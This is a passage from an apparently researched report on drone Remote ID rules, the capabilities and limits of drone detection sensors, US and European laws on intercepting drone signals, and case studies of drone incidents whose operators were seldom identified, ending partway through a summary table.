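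The FAA decided that local broadcasts were enough for the flights it then allowed. Its estimate of the rule's net cost over ten years fell from $582 million to $227 million. It also dropped the requirement to keep six months of records and said it had no plans to collect or keep the broadcasts. If nobody near a drone is running a receiver, there will be no record of its signal to search later.

Such gaps are likely because receivers have limited range. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that in a study for the FAA led by Ryan Wallace of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, receivers reliably picked up drones within one mile and almost never beyond ten. A receiver with a one-mile range covers about 3.1 square miles, but coverage areas must overlap to leave no gaps, so each receiver in a large network adds at most about 2.6 square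 miles. Covering the roughly 300 square miles of New York City would take at least 115 receivers, even if no buildings blocked the signals.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was planning an app to give police the names linked to drones' serial numbers. In its reply to GAO, DHS similarly warned that the app's full benefits would require an extensive network of receivers, which was still at an early planning stage.

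### From an officer's phone to a pilot

Suppose a drone is hovering outside someone's third-floor window and the resident calls the police. If everything works, an officer arrives, opens an app and sees the drone's serial number and the pilot's position in a nearby car park. The officer walks there and speaks to the pilot. The officer can also use the serial number to find the registered owner's name and compare it with the pilot's.

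The officer may have no receiver, or may not know that an ordinary phone can serve as one. The rule does not require police forces to have receivers. When GAO contacted tribal, state and local police for its 2024 report, they knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. One local agency thought it could help but did not know how to use it. GAO chose the groups it interviewed for their involvement in drone policy and on the recommendation of others in the field, so they do not represent all US police. If anything, police forces chosen this way are likely to know more than average.

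Even with the right app, the officer has to come within range before the drone lands and shuts down. If the journey takes 20 minutes and the flight lasts 15, there will be no signal when the officer arrives. The resident could have recorded the serial number, but only with an app ready. The range a manufacturer advertises may not be much help, since *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* found that results in operation differed from manufacturers' specifications.

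### How many drones transmit

A drone may also not broadcast at all. McNabb reports that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting during Wallace's study, which analysed 4.6 million data points from more than 6,000 flights. Commercial UAV News' *The Report That Might Explain the Delay in Part 108* explains that the data came from fixed receivers at selected sites. The percentages call for some caution, both because the sites were selected and because a Remote ID receiver cannot count drones that send nothing. They must therefore depend on a comparison with some other record, such as registrations. A follow-on project, ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, combines detection, registration and survey data, which should allow a better estimate.

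Rupprecht Law's *Remote ID Compliance Research* examined registrations for aircraft from DJI, Talos, EA Vision and XAG, and found that 4,612 of the aircraft, or 61.83%, appeared not to comply. Jonathan Rupprecht, the lawyer behind the site, had earlier argued a case against the rule. His sample included only about 7,460 aircraft, whereas the FAA estimated the US commercial fleet at around 727,000 at the end of 2022, so the percentage cannot be generalized to all drones. Within this sample, owners of drones without a built-in system had hardly ever registered an add-on module.

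This suggests that careless operators transmit Remote ID when the manufacturer has built it in, and rarely do otherwise. But a drone with a built-in transmitter may also fail to comply. DroneDJ (2024) reported that SkySafe, a company that sells drone-tracking services, found in tests that updates to DJI's Mini 3 and Mini 4 Pro stopped them from transmitting when fitted with standard batteries. With those batteries the drones weigh less than 250 grams, so hobbyists may legally fly them without Remote ID, but commercial pilots may not and could break the rule by installing an update.

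When people objected that criminals would ignore the rule, the FAA argued that if law-abiding pilots transmit, a drone that doesn't will stand out and police can concentrate on it. How well this works depends on how often drones fail to transmit for innocent reasons. As with the clues on the German wiki, silence is strong evidence only if evasive pilots are much more likely than others to fly without transmitting.

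If evasive pilots never transmit and only 5% of other pilots are silent, a drone's silence multiplies the odds that its pilot is evasive by 20. That factor falls to 2 if half of other pilots are silent, as the figure for commercial drones suggests, and to 1.5 if two-thirds are, as among recreational drones. An officer who treated every silent drone as a threat would mostly be investigating people who had not bought a module or whose drones were too light to need one.

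Pilots whose drones do transmit may also break the rules. Wallace's team compared the signals with the FAA's database of flight authorisations and found many high flights made without approval while the drones were broadcasting their serial numbers. Remote ID can deter such flights only if pilots expect someone to receive the signal and act on it.

The FAA can fine pilots who don't comply with the Remote ID rule or suspend their licences, as Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* explains. But if a drone isn't broadcasting Remote ID, the FAA must find its pilot some other way before it can punish them. Radar, cameras and other sensors can sometimes locate such a drone, but they don't supply its serial number.

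### False broadcasts

The signal an officer receives may be wrong, sometimes by accident. SkySafe found that 43% of the Parrot drones broadcasting Remote ID sent identifiers that did not comply with the US standard, because older models followed an earlier French standard. An officer who looks up such an identifier in a police database may find no match, even though the owner has not tried to hide.

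Someone can forge a Remote ID message because the rule does not require a digital signature. A signature is a code calculated from a message with a secret key, and it lets the recipient check who sent the message and whether anyone has altered it. Without one, an app can check that a Remote ID message has the right format, but not that it came from the drone whose serial number it contains. The ban on encryption does not prevent the use of signatures, since a signed message can remain readable to everyone.

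The rule's existing safeguards address other problems. Error correction repairs accidental damage to a message in transit, but a false message can arrive undamaged. Manufacturers must also make the equipment tamper-resistant, and the FAA suggested anti-tamper stickers as one cheap way to do so. A sticker may discourage an owner from altering a drone's transmitter, but it doesn't stop someone from transmitting false messages from another device.

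The FAA originally proposed cybersecurity protections for broadcasts as well as for internet reports. It removed them when it dropped internet reporting, agreeing with a drone pilots' group that radio broadcasts raised no cybersecurity concerns. That is reasonable if the concern is break-ins to a supplier's computers, but it overlooks forgery. Several people had warned the FAA that false broadcasts could make drones appear to be flying where there were none.

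A signal for a drone that doesn't exist wastes police time, and a false pilot position sends the officer to the wrong place. A copied serial number is worse, because it can lead police to an innocent owner. The officer can catch some false signals by comparing the broadcast position with the drone overhead, but can verify the serial number only by getting hold of the drone. A serial number received on a phone is therefore a good lead, but weak proof on its own against an owner who denies having flown that day.

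### From the serial number to a name

If the pilot has left before the officer arrives, the officer needs the FAA's register to identify the drone's owner. The public cannot search the register by serial number. Until 8 September 2023, the FAA's privacy notice allowed the agency to share owners' details with police only when they were relevant to the FAA's own enforcement. The revised notice also allows sharing for investigations of other possible violations of the law. For example, the resident's complaint about a drone at the window might qualify as harassment under state law.

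Even with permission, identifying a drone's owner was slow. According to GAO's 2024 report, an officer had to send the serial number to an agent in the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program, who would look up the owner. The program had 25 such agents for the whole country in January 2024, and they also dealt with matters such as drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed on the subject said relying on these agents would significantly delay their response.

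A two-day wait matters much more when the drone is still in the air and may be dangerous than when a detective is building a case and can use the name a week later. The pilot's broadcast position is available immediately, but only during the flight.

In April 2026, GAO closed one of its four recommendations, on helping police use Remote ID, after the FAA showed that it had demonstrated a look-up application at a public safety conference in Virginia in March. GAO had also accepted the FAA's work on DiSCVR, an electronic connection to the register, for which the FAA supplied documentation in January 2026. DiSCVR lets authorised users retrieve registration details and flight authorisations. Parts of DHS have access under an agreement, but the Department of Justice chose not to take part and has no direct access.

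The recommendation on DHS's own app remains open. DHS first expected to finish the work by April 2025, then by August 2025. It did not immediately answer when GAO asked again in January 2026. The recommendation that the FAA find a way to provide live, networked data on drones' positions is also open. In May 2026 the FAA said that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would resolve this.

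An officer with access to the new tools should no longer have to wait two days. But demonstrating the tools at a conference does not train most of the country's police, and a faster register does not help an officer who never received the drone's serial number.

The register also lists an owner, who may not be the pilot. The owner may have lent the drone, sold it to someone who never registered it, or had it stolen. Most drones in Wallace's study appeared for only one month, which McNabb takes as a hint of high turnover, but their owners may have flown elsewhere, out of range of the fixed receivers. Either way, the officer still has to ask the owner who had the drone that evening and then check the answer.

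### The privacy challenge

Tyler Brennan, a drone user, and his shop, RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule. They argued that making pilots broadcast their position amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant, violating the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The court rejected the challenge in July 2022 in *Brennan v. Dickson*, an opinion written by Judge Cornelia Pillard.

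Brennan challenged the whole rule before anyone had used it against him, so he had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every application. The court said that people normally fly drones in open view of others, and so generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the drone's location or their own during a flight.

Long-term tracking of someone's public movements can still count as a search, and Brennan relied on Supreme Court cases about mobile phone records and a tracker on a car. Pillard distinguished those cases on several grounds. The rule requires pilots to install a transmitter but does not order police to monitor it. The signal is local, and recreational pilots fly for an average of only about 94 minutes a month, whereas the phone records covered 127 days. The rule also does not authorise the government to store flight records for later searches. The serial number does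 not reveal a name, and only the FAA could match it to one, for purposes of airspace safety and security.

The short range and lack of stored records that help protect law-abiding pilots from being followed for months also make it hard to find a pilot the day after a harmful flight. Some of the court's reasons for allowing Remote ID would not apply to a system with longer range or stored records.

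One reason has already weakened, because the FAA's 2023 privacy notice gave police wider access to owners' names than the court had described a year earlier. The FAA has also acknowledged that private individuals could build systems to collect and combine broadcasts, though without names from its register. The court expressly left pilots free to bring new cases over particular uses of Remote ID, such as prolonged tracking or surveillance of someone flying at home.

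### The European Union, Britain and China

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, told the FAA during the consultation that EU rules also made local broadcasting mandatory and internet reporting optional. Most new standard models have had to broadcast since January 2024. European drones also transmit the operator's registration number, so the signal points to a registered person or company as well as to a machine. The FAA considered adding a registration number but decided against it, partly because pilots would probably have to enter it themselves and could leave it out or enter a false one.

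Britain's Remote ID requirement took effect later, in January 2026, for new drones in most official product classes. It is due to extend to most older and home-built drones with cameras in January 2028. Until then, a drone flying over a British town without broadcasting Remote ID may well be legal.

China requires both methods. Under national regulations in force since January 2024, owners register under their real names, small drones broadcast their identity, and all but the lightest must also report to a government platform during flight. Investigators there should have the searchable record that the FAA gave up, but the state also monitors ordinary pilots much more closely. A drone that neither broadcasts nor reports would still be missing from that record. Beijing has gone further by banning private possession and storage of drones in the city from 15 November 2026.

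## What drone detection can and cannot find

Counter-drone systems use radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones. These can detect a drone that does not broadcast Remote ID, because it still reflects light and radio waves, makes noise and usually exchanges radio signals with its pilot. The table compares the four kinds of sensor, with range ratings from *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of UAVs* (2024).

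| Sensor | What it picks up | What it reports | Range | What misleads it | Can it locate the pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Echoes of its own radio waves | Position, speed, rough size | Medium to extreme | Birds, echoes from the ground | No |
| Radio receiver | Control, telemetry and video signals | Type of drone and, with several antennas, its position | Good | Other radio traffic | Yes, if the controller is transmitting |
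| Camera or infrared | Light or heat | An image | Medium | Distant birds | Only if the pilot is in view |
| Microphones | Noise from motors and propellers | Type and direction | Short | Background noise | No |

Detection range depends on the drone, the equipment and the surroundings. For a small quadcopter, it is roughly a few hundred metres with microphones and up to several kilometres with a good radar.

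### Radar

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes to measure an object's distance. If the object is moving towards or away from the radar, the echo's frequency shifts, which gives the object's speed. The strength of the echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return an equally strong echo. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) gives a cross-section of 0.02 square metres for the DJI Flame Wheel F450, a quadcopter.

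The outgoing wave spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance $R$, and the echo spreads in the same way on its return. The power that comes back is therefore

$$P_r = \frac{k\,\sigma}{R^4}$$

where $\sigma$ is the radar cross-section and $k$ depends on the radar. If the radar needs at least the power $P_{\min}$ to register an echo, its greatest range is

$$R_{\max} = \left(\frac{k\,\sigma}{P_{\min}}\right)^{1/4}$$

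A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, so a cross-section 100 times smaller cuts the range by a factor of $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$. A radar that detects a 2-square-metre target at 10 kilometres would detect the 0.02-square-metre quadcopter at about 3.2 kilometres. It would need 100 times the power to detect the quadcopter at 10 kilometres.

Radars built to track aircraft can also miss drones, because their designers filter out echoes from small, slow, low-flying objects. Relaxing those filters lets in drones but also birds, which have similar radar cross-sections. A drone close to the ground can also be lost among echoes from trees and buildings. Finer resolution helps to separate the drone from its surroundings. *Securing your Airspace* (2021) calculates that a radar with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz can distinguish objects whose distances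 from the radar differ by 15 centimetres, but the high-frequency radars that offer such bandwidths cost more.

Spinning propellers produce small additional frequency shifts, called micro-Doppler, which help to tell a drone from a bird. But propellers are mostly plastic, and their echoes are 20 to 25 decibels (about 100 to 300 times) weaker than the body's. By the fourth-root rule, the radar in the example would detect the propellers only within about a kilometre, if it needed as strong an echo from them as from the body. For the first two kilometres of the drone's approach, it would track the drone but couldn't use micro-Doppler to tell it from a bird.

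*A review of UAV Visual Detection and Tracking Methods* (2023) concludes that radar cannot tell a hovering or slow drone from other objects, while the 2024 survey rates radar as good at detecting slow drones. The difference may be due to the type of radar. A hovering drone's propellers keep turning, which gives a radar that measures micro-Doppler some movement to detect, but a radar that relies on the movement of the whole aircraft has none.

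Radar cannot pick out the pilot from the many other objects that reflect its signal. A track that begins at take-off could show police where to look, but the first few metres of a flight are the hardest to follow.

### Radio receivers

A radio receiver scans for signals between a drone and its controller, measures properties such as frequency and timing, and compares them with a library of known drones. The Department of Defense's March 2026 guide, *Counter-UAS Operations*, explains that a receiver with several antennas can also determine the direction and location of the drone, the controller or both. Two receivers in different places each measure a bearing to the transmitter, which is where the two lines cross. An error of 2 degrees moves a line about 70 metres sideways at a distance of 2 kilometres, so police may still have to search a car park or a block of flats.

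Crowded airwaves make drones harder to detect. In a letter to airports, the FAA (2018) reported that it had found more sources of interference than expected and that the interference sometimes made detection impossible. An official of the Transportation Security Administration, which handles security at US airports, later told Defense Daily about a similar loss of performance.

The method also depends on the drone transmitting a recognisable signal. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety Enforcement* (2024), a report to Congress, warns that most detection systems rely too heavily on known signals and may have little or no effect against a drone that sends an unknown signal or none. The 2024 survey is too sweeping in marking radio triangulation as unable to detect "rogue" drones at all, because an ordinary drone flown illegally by hand emits the same signals as one flown legally.

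A pilot can avoid those signals in several ways. Many drones can fly a route stored beforehand, so the controller has nothing to transmit, though the drone may still reveal its own position by sending video or telemetry. Other drones unreel a thin optical fibre as they fly. The fibre carries the commands and video, so neither end needs a radio, but it also leads back to the pilot, and someone who found it in time could try to follow it.

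Drones can also use the LTE mobile network, and the Department of Defense notes that both LTE and fibre links are becoming more common. A drone on LTE transmits, but its signal resembles a phone's, and the pilot may be in another city. The mobile company's subscriber records may then be a better lead to the pilot than any receiver, much as a model provider's records may help identify an agent's operator.

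When radio detection fails, radar, cameras or microphones may still find the aircraft. But none of them can reliably find the pilot, so stopping radio transmissions hides the pilot much better than it hides the drone. The FAA told Congress that finding the pilot during a flight had been a challenge even for its federal partners.

### Cameras and microphones

A camera can show that an object has four rotors and whether it is carrying a package, more directly than any other sensor here. Infrared cameras detect heat, so they also work in the dark. Both kinds need a clear line of sight, which fog or a building can block.

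Cameras also need enough pixels to identify a drone. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers a 10-degree field of view, a drone 35 centimetres across would fill about four pixels at 1 kilometre, and a bird of the same size would look much the same. Zooming in gives more detail but covers less sky, so security teams often use radar or a radio receiver to find the object and then point a camera at it.

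Microphones can detect a drone by the sound of its motors and propellers, even if it sends no radio signals. They are useful where buildings obstruct radar, but traffic or wind can drown out the drone. The sound also arrives late, taking about 1.5 seconds to travel 500 metres. In that time, a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves about 22 metres.

### False alarms and combined sensors

Suppose a radar tracks 10,000 birds a day and mistakes 1% of them for drones. It will raise 100 false alarms a day. If one drone appears each day and the radar detects it, only 1 in 101 alarms is real. If a drone appears once every ten days, only 1 in 1,001 is. Staff then have good reason to doubt every alarm, even though the radar classifies 99% of birds correctly. The FAA's 2018 letter warned that sorting out false positives took a great deal of manpower.

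A second sensor can reduce the false alarms or the missed drones, depending on how the staff combine the two. Assume that each sensor catches 90% of drones and wrongly flags 1% of birds, and that their errors are independent:

| When the system raises an alarm | Drones caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports a drone | 90% | 100 |
| Either of two sensors reports one | 99% | 199 |
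| Both sensors report one | 81% | 1 |

Real errors are rarely independent. A distant gull may trigger false alarms on both a radar and a camera, in which case requiring both to agree removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests. Radar and radio receivers share fewer errors, because birds don't transmit radio signals. But a system that required a radio signal before raising an alarm would also miss every drone that doesn't transmit, including the ones that evasive pilots fly.

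A common compromise is to raise the alarm with one sensor and check it with another, which the FAA's *UAS Detection, Mitigation, and Response on Airports* calls primary and secondary validation. A camera check can filter out many false alarms caused by birds without discarding silent drones, if the object is close enough and the weather is clear.

Field tests support combining sensors. After exercises in San Diego and Philadelphia in 2019, the FAA concluded that no single technology gave complete coverage, particularly in cities. A later trial in Cape May, New Jersey, had better results. Researchers flew more than 100 home-built and commercial drones over two weeks in April 2025, and the equipment detected and identified all of them, according to an FAA video cited in Mobility Engineering's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*. This shows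 that good equipment can find many kinds of drone when the people running it expect them. It does not show how many birds the same equipment would mistake for drones over a year at an airport.

Buyers have reason to ask for tests like these. In a joint legal advisory, the FAA, the Department of Justice, the Federal Communications Commission and DHS (2020) noted that the FAA had seen significant differences between vendors' claims and real performance. INTERPOL cautions, however, that the results of its September 2021 drone exercise at Oslo's airport may not reliably predict later performance.

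### Who may intercept a drone's signals

US surveillance law treats radio receivers differently from other drone detectors. Radar, cameras and microphones do not intercept communications, so they are less likely to cause legal trouble, according to the 2020 advisory. A radio receiver may fall under two criminal laws. The Wiretap Act restricts intercepting the content of communications, and the Pen/Trap Statute restricts capturing the information that accompanies it, such as a device's serial number. Police can obtain a court order under the Pen/Trap Statute for an ongoing criminal investigation, but a stadium or a private airport operator cannot.

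The Department of Defense's guide argues that detection is lawful if it analyses how a drone transmits without reading the message. That may be enough to show that a certain type of drone is nearby, but it is much less help in extracting a serial number or the pilot's coordinates from the control signal, which are the details that could identify someone. Remote ID largely avoids the problem, because pilots must broadcast these details for anyone to read.

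For years Congress exempted only the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security from these laws, along with some FAA testing. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to use detection technology in enforcement but did not give the agency the exemption it needed to operate radio receivers for that purpose. The FAA relied on data from the FBI and DHS instead.

The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, became law on 18 December 2025. It lets trained state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison staff intercept drone signals and, with further training, disable drones. It also broadened the purposes for which the Justice Department and DHS may act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). The new state and local powers expire at the end of 2031, according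 to an FCC order (2026).

The detailed rule took effect on 1 July 2026. Officers who only detect drones and warn their pilots take a free online course and pass a test. Those who will jam, seize or destroy drones must normally attend a two-week FBI course. By 1 July the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, while the United States has tens of thousands of state and local forces. The number of officers qualified to detect drones should grow much faster because their course is online.

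DHS's rule, *6 CFR Part 124*, covers serial numbers and pilot positions that police obtain by intercepting a drone's signals, but not detection by radar, cameras, infrared or microphones. Police may intercept signals to protect people and places from a credible threat, but not solely to collect evidence for a prosecution. If they come across evidence during a lawful protective operation, they may use it in court. A detective who wants to intercept signals only to build a case against a nuisance pilot would still need a court order.

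Police must also delete intercepted communications within 180 days unless an exception applies, such as a continuing criminal investigation (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule*, 2026). If someone complains seven months after a flight, the data may be gone. Private companies may sell detection services that don't require the exemption, but the Act does not give them or their customers the new power to intercept.

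Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes a separate dispute over jamming. CTIA, a wireless industry association, petitioned the FCC for stronger protection against interference with lawful communications and argued that Congress had not exempted local police from the ban on jamming.

Europe has no single equivalent of the US act, and national laws largely determine who may intercept a drone's signals. In Britain, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offence to use radio equipment, without lawful authority, to learn the contents, sender or addressee of a message meant for someone else. Norway also places strict legal limits on counter-drone systems, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

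Even radar needs permission, because it transmits. In July 2026 the British communications regulator Ofcom proposed a new licence for drone-detection radar that prisons, power stations and airports could use (sUAS News, *Protection for prisons, power stations and airports against hostile drones*, 2026). British police are also due to receive new tracking technology (Tahir, *UK police to get new technology to track drones near airports*, 2026).

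### Detecting, classifying and attributing

Detection shows that something is there, classification shows that it is a drone, and attribution identifies who is operating it. Each step needs its own evidence. The same is true of noticing a harm, recognising that an AI agent was involved, and finding the agent's operator.

People often see something in the air but cannot establish that it was a drone. AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans* describes more than 6,000 reports of drones, many from pilots, that the FAA had received since 2014. For most of these reports, the agency could not verify that a small drone was involved, because drones are hard to identify from a cockpit and radar usually misses them.

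With suitable sensors, police can classify a drone without being able to identify its operator. During one July, Norwegian police detected 125 drone flights around Oslo's airport, of which only two had approval. Finding the people responsible for the other 123 would take further work. According to the FAA's airport guidance, the sensors also cannot establish a pilot's intentions.

That further work often falls to local police. In GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), FAA inspectors said reports from state and local police were generally their most useful source in drone investigations. But 9 of the 11 law enforcement agencies GAO consulted said officers might not know how to respond to a drone or what to tell the FAA.

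Conditions were much better at the Super Bowls of 2019 to 2021, where federal teams had the authority to intercept signals and knew when and where to expect illegal flights. They detected 236 drones in the restricted airspace. The FAA opened 144 investigations and took 84 enforcement actions, about one for every three detections. One pilot may account for several detections, so this ratio does not measure the share of pilots whom investigators identified. At the 2021 game in Tampa, the FBI seized a drone and opened a criminal investigation without knowing who had flown it.

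## Drone incursions that were never attributed, and some that were

Police and armed forces have investigated several well-known drone incidents for months without finding an operator. In some, they could not establish that a drone had been there. When they did find an operator, they had usually recovered the drone or pieces of it.

### Gatwick Airport, 2018

Reports of drones near the runways closed London's Gatwick Airport repeatedly over three days in December 2018. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights. DRONELIFE (2020) puts the number of passengers turned away at around 120,000, while other accounts put the number affected at 140,000.

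Sussex Police arrested a local couple, Paul and Elaine Gait, who turned out to have nothing to do with the drone sightings. The force never charged anyone. According to DroneDJ (2020), an independent review found that detectives had looked at 96 people of interest and ruled them all out. Police closed the £790,000 inquiry in September 2019. According to The Journal, they have said that some witnesses may have seen the force's own drones.

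Britain had no Remote ID requirement at the time, so an absent signal would have told the detectives nothing.

### Langley Air Force Base, 2023

Drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to F-22 fighters, on 17 nights in December 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Jerusalem Post. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed the incursions ten months later, when the military was still trying to work out who had controlled the drones (WHRO, *The Pentagon confirmed a swarm of drones violated Langley airspace*, 2024). A base spokesperson had earlier said that none of the flights appeared hostile, according to Task & Purpose.

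General Gregory Guillot, who took over the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD two months after the flights, gave CBS News two reasons such cases are hard to solve. NORAD and the FAA still lacked equipment that could detect a swarm of drones flying low over a base. And once the drones left Langley's perimeter, responsibility passed to the Coast Guard, the FAA, the FBI and local police, with no single agency in charge. The pilots were probably outside the perimeter too, so the search for them also had no single leader.

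The flights fell within the FAA's grace period for Remote ID, so even a careless pilot might have been silent.

### New Jersey, 2024

In late 2024, people in New Jersey and nearby states began reporting mysterious drones at night. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips within a few weeks and got about 100 leads from them, according to a joint statement by four federal bodies, reprinted by AAAE (2024), an association of airport executives.

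The same statement, quoted by WOKV, said the sightings were a mixture of aeroplanes, helicopters, stars, and lawful drones flown by companies, hobbyists and police. DHS and the FBI had already announced that they had no evidence of a threat or a foreign connection (DHS, 2024). In January 2025 the new White House put more weight on lawful drones, saying the FAA had authorised many of the flights for research and other purposes.

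These explanations cover the sightings as a group and don't establish what any one witness saw. A resident could have used a Remote ID receiver app to match some of the lights to drones that were broadcasting, and police could then have set those reports aside. This could have helped clear innocent pilots, even if Remote ID never identified a guilty one.

### The European airport closures of 2025

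Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for about four hours on the evening of 22 September 2025, after an employee reported two large drones. The closure affected about 20,000 passengers, according to *Drones over Copenhagen airport disrupt air traffic* (Rothe, 2025). Over the next few days, people reported drones at several other Danish airports and at military bases.

Nine months later Copenhagen police closed the case without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at the airport (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). Officers had interviewed witnesses, watched video recordings and reviewed technical data on air and ship traffic, according to B.T.'s *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning* (2026).

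B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reports that the broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 Danish police districts for the results of their investigations. Eight had reached conclusions, and none of those eight could say with certainty that illegal drones had been flying, including one that had also checked radar and telephone data.

The Danish military is more confident. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), a public summary of a classified review by the country's Defence Command, covers nearly 200 reports that military units made between 22 September and 6 October. The command concludes from soldiers' reports and technical information that drones were present in several cases. At one air station, soldiers confirmed a sighting with thermal equipment and tried to jam the drones, without visible effect. The command also considers it very likely that some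 of the reported objects were not drones, and mentions one that might have been a glider.

The police and the military can both be right, because they were mostly investigating different places. But the technical information behind the military's conclusion is not public, and neither the defence minister nor the chief of defence would say who flew the drones.

Not knowing the operator also made it harder to decide who should respond. Forsvarskommandoen explains that only a state can violate another state's sovereignty, so the military has to know whose drone it is before it can call a flight a violation. Until then, an unauthorised flight is normally an ordinary offence for the police to handle.

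Munich Airport also suspended flights on the nights of 2 and 3 October 2025, as did the airports at Brussels and Liège on 4 November. Bavarian police attributed two further brief disruptions at Munich in 2026 to hobby drone pilots who had ignored a no-fly zone enlarged for Oktoberfest, according to *Erweiterte Drohnenverbotszone vielfach missachtet* (2026). The 2026 incidents don't explain the 2025 closures, but they show that hobbyists with no state backing can disrupt an airport.

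### Newport News, 2024, and the Palisades fire, 2025

In January 2024 a Chinese graduate student used a drone to photograph naval vessels at the shipyards in Newport News, Virginia. The drone got stuck in a tree, and he asked a resident for help and spoke to the police officers who came. He left the drone behind and flew out of the state, but the police already knew who he was. Federal agents recovered the drone and found the photographs on it. He pleaded guilty and received a six-month prison sentence.

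A year later a drone struck a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and tore a hole in its wing. The crew landed safely. The FBI recovered fragments of the drone and traced them to a man who had launched it from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. He pleaded guilty to flying it unsafely.

In the public accounts of both cases, Remote ID played no part in finding the pilot. Neither man seems to have been evasive before things went wrong, and the Newport News student introduced himself to witnesses.

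### Leipzig/Halle Airport, 2026

In the most serious case, a drone carrying explosives came down near a Ukrainian cargo aircraft at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany on the night of 4–5 August 2026. It did not explode, and a police bomb squad made it safe. According to The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026), the attackers had planned to use three drones, but two were destroyed during take-off and the detonator on the third failed.

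The Insider relies on a report by the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, which obtained the investigators' files. Investigators found DNA on an antenna used to control the drones and matched it to police records in Finland and Lithuania. The DNA belonged to a Belarusian, Andrei K., whom Finnish police had suspected of theft and who is also suspected of setting fire to a hardware store in Poland in 2024.

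According to the files, a second suspect, a Russian named Oleg L., apparently oversaw preparations and logistics. German security agencies believe he is an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. He flew into Berlin from Turkey and left for Serbia, and investigators think he is now in Russia. The agencies knew of his possible GRU ties when he arrived but did not put him under surveillance.

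DNA on the antenna is strong evidence that Andrei K. handled it, but not that he flew the drone. The published case against Oleg L. rests on his movements and on what the security agencies believe about him. No court has tested the evidence against either man.

Germany formally blamed Russia for the Leipzig airport drone attack on 1 September. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt cited police investigations, the pattern of the attack and intelligence findings (Höller, 2026, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*). Russian President Vladimir Putin accused the German government of falsifying evidence. The government withheld its concrete evidence to protect the investigation, according to RTL's *Drohnenanschlagsversuch auf Leipziger Flughafen* (2026), so the public knows the details mainly through leaked files.

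### First lesson: establish that an event happened before seeking a culprit

The Copenhagen case shows how a mistaken sighting can produce others. sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026) retells an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet. The first witness described a square object about 1.5 metres across with a propeller at each corner, but told police she had never seen a real drone. After four interviews and an expert analysis of a colleague's phone video, police concluded that the large light was a training plane and the small, zigzagging light was a reflection inside the camera lens. Police had also sent up a helicopter to look for drones, and they told another colleague that this was what he saw later that evening when he thought he saw a drone.

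These findings explain one video and a few witnesses' reports. When police closed the case, they said more cautiously that they could not rule out drones, presumably to allow for the other reports. Even so, the helicopter shows why a second sighting may add little. If the first report caused the second, the two together are not much stronger evidence than the first alone.

The number of reports is also a weak measure of drone activity. The Danish military sent out extra soldiers to watch the sky, and reports rose in the same period. Until 29 September, it labelled every report a "drone incident", whether or not anyone had confirmed a drone. Forsvarskommandoen, the Danish Defence Command, also admits that it did not clearly know how much drone activity was normal over its bases, so it could not accurately judge how much it had increased.

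Distance is another source of error, because an observer looking at a strange object in the dark sees only how wide it appears. An airliner 36 metres across at a height of 2,800 metres looks as wide as an object just over 2 metres across at 175 metres:

$$36 \times \frac{175}{2800} \approx 2.3$$

On 28 September, someone saw a flying object at the Borris training area. Shortly afterwards, a flight-tracking service showed a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. About ten minutes later, witnesses described an object at 150 to 200 metres, and soldiers fired 43 shots at it. Forsvarskommandoen found no relevant flights over the area at the time of the shots and considers it unlikely that the soldiers fired at a crewed aircraft, but it does not say that they hit a drone.

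DroneXL (2025) reported as early as October that, according to the Danish broadcaster DR, authorities had privately confirmed several of the sightings were conventional aircraft. Publishing those results would have helped people judge how far to trust the remaining reports.

The lesson fits Copenhagen and New Jersey well, but it can't apply in the first few minutes of an incident. An airport has to act on a doubtful report because a collision would be far worse than a delay, and police who wait for proof that a drone exists will arrive after its pilot has left. A government deciding whether to blame someone for an attack doesn't have to act that quickly.

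### Second lesson: recovered hardware often does what live detection does not

| Incident | Evidence of a drone | Person identified | What led to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatwick, 2018 | Sightings, some perhaps of police drones | None | |
| Langley, 2023 | Incursions confirmed by the Pentagon | None made public | |
| Newport News, 2024 | Recovered drone | Graduate student | He spoke to a resident and police |
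| New Jersey, 2024 | Sightings of lawful drones, aircraft and stars | None | |
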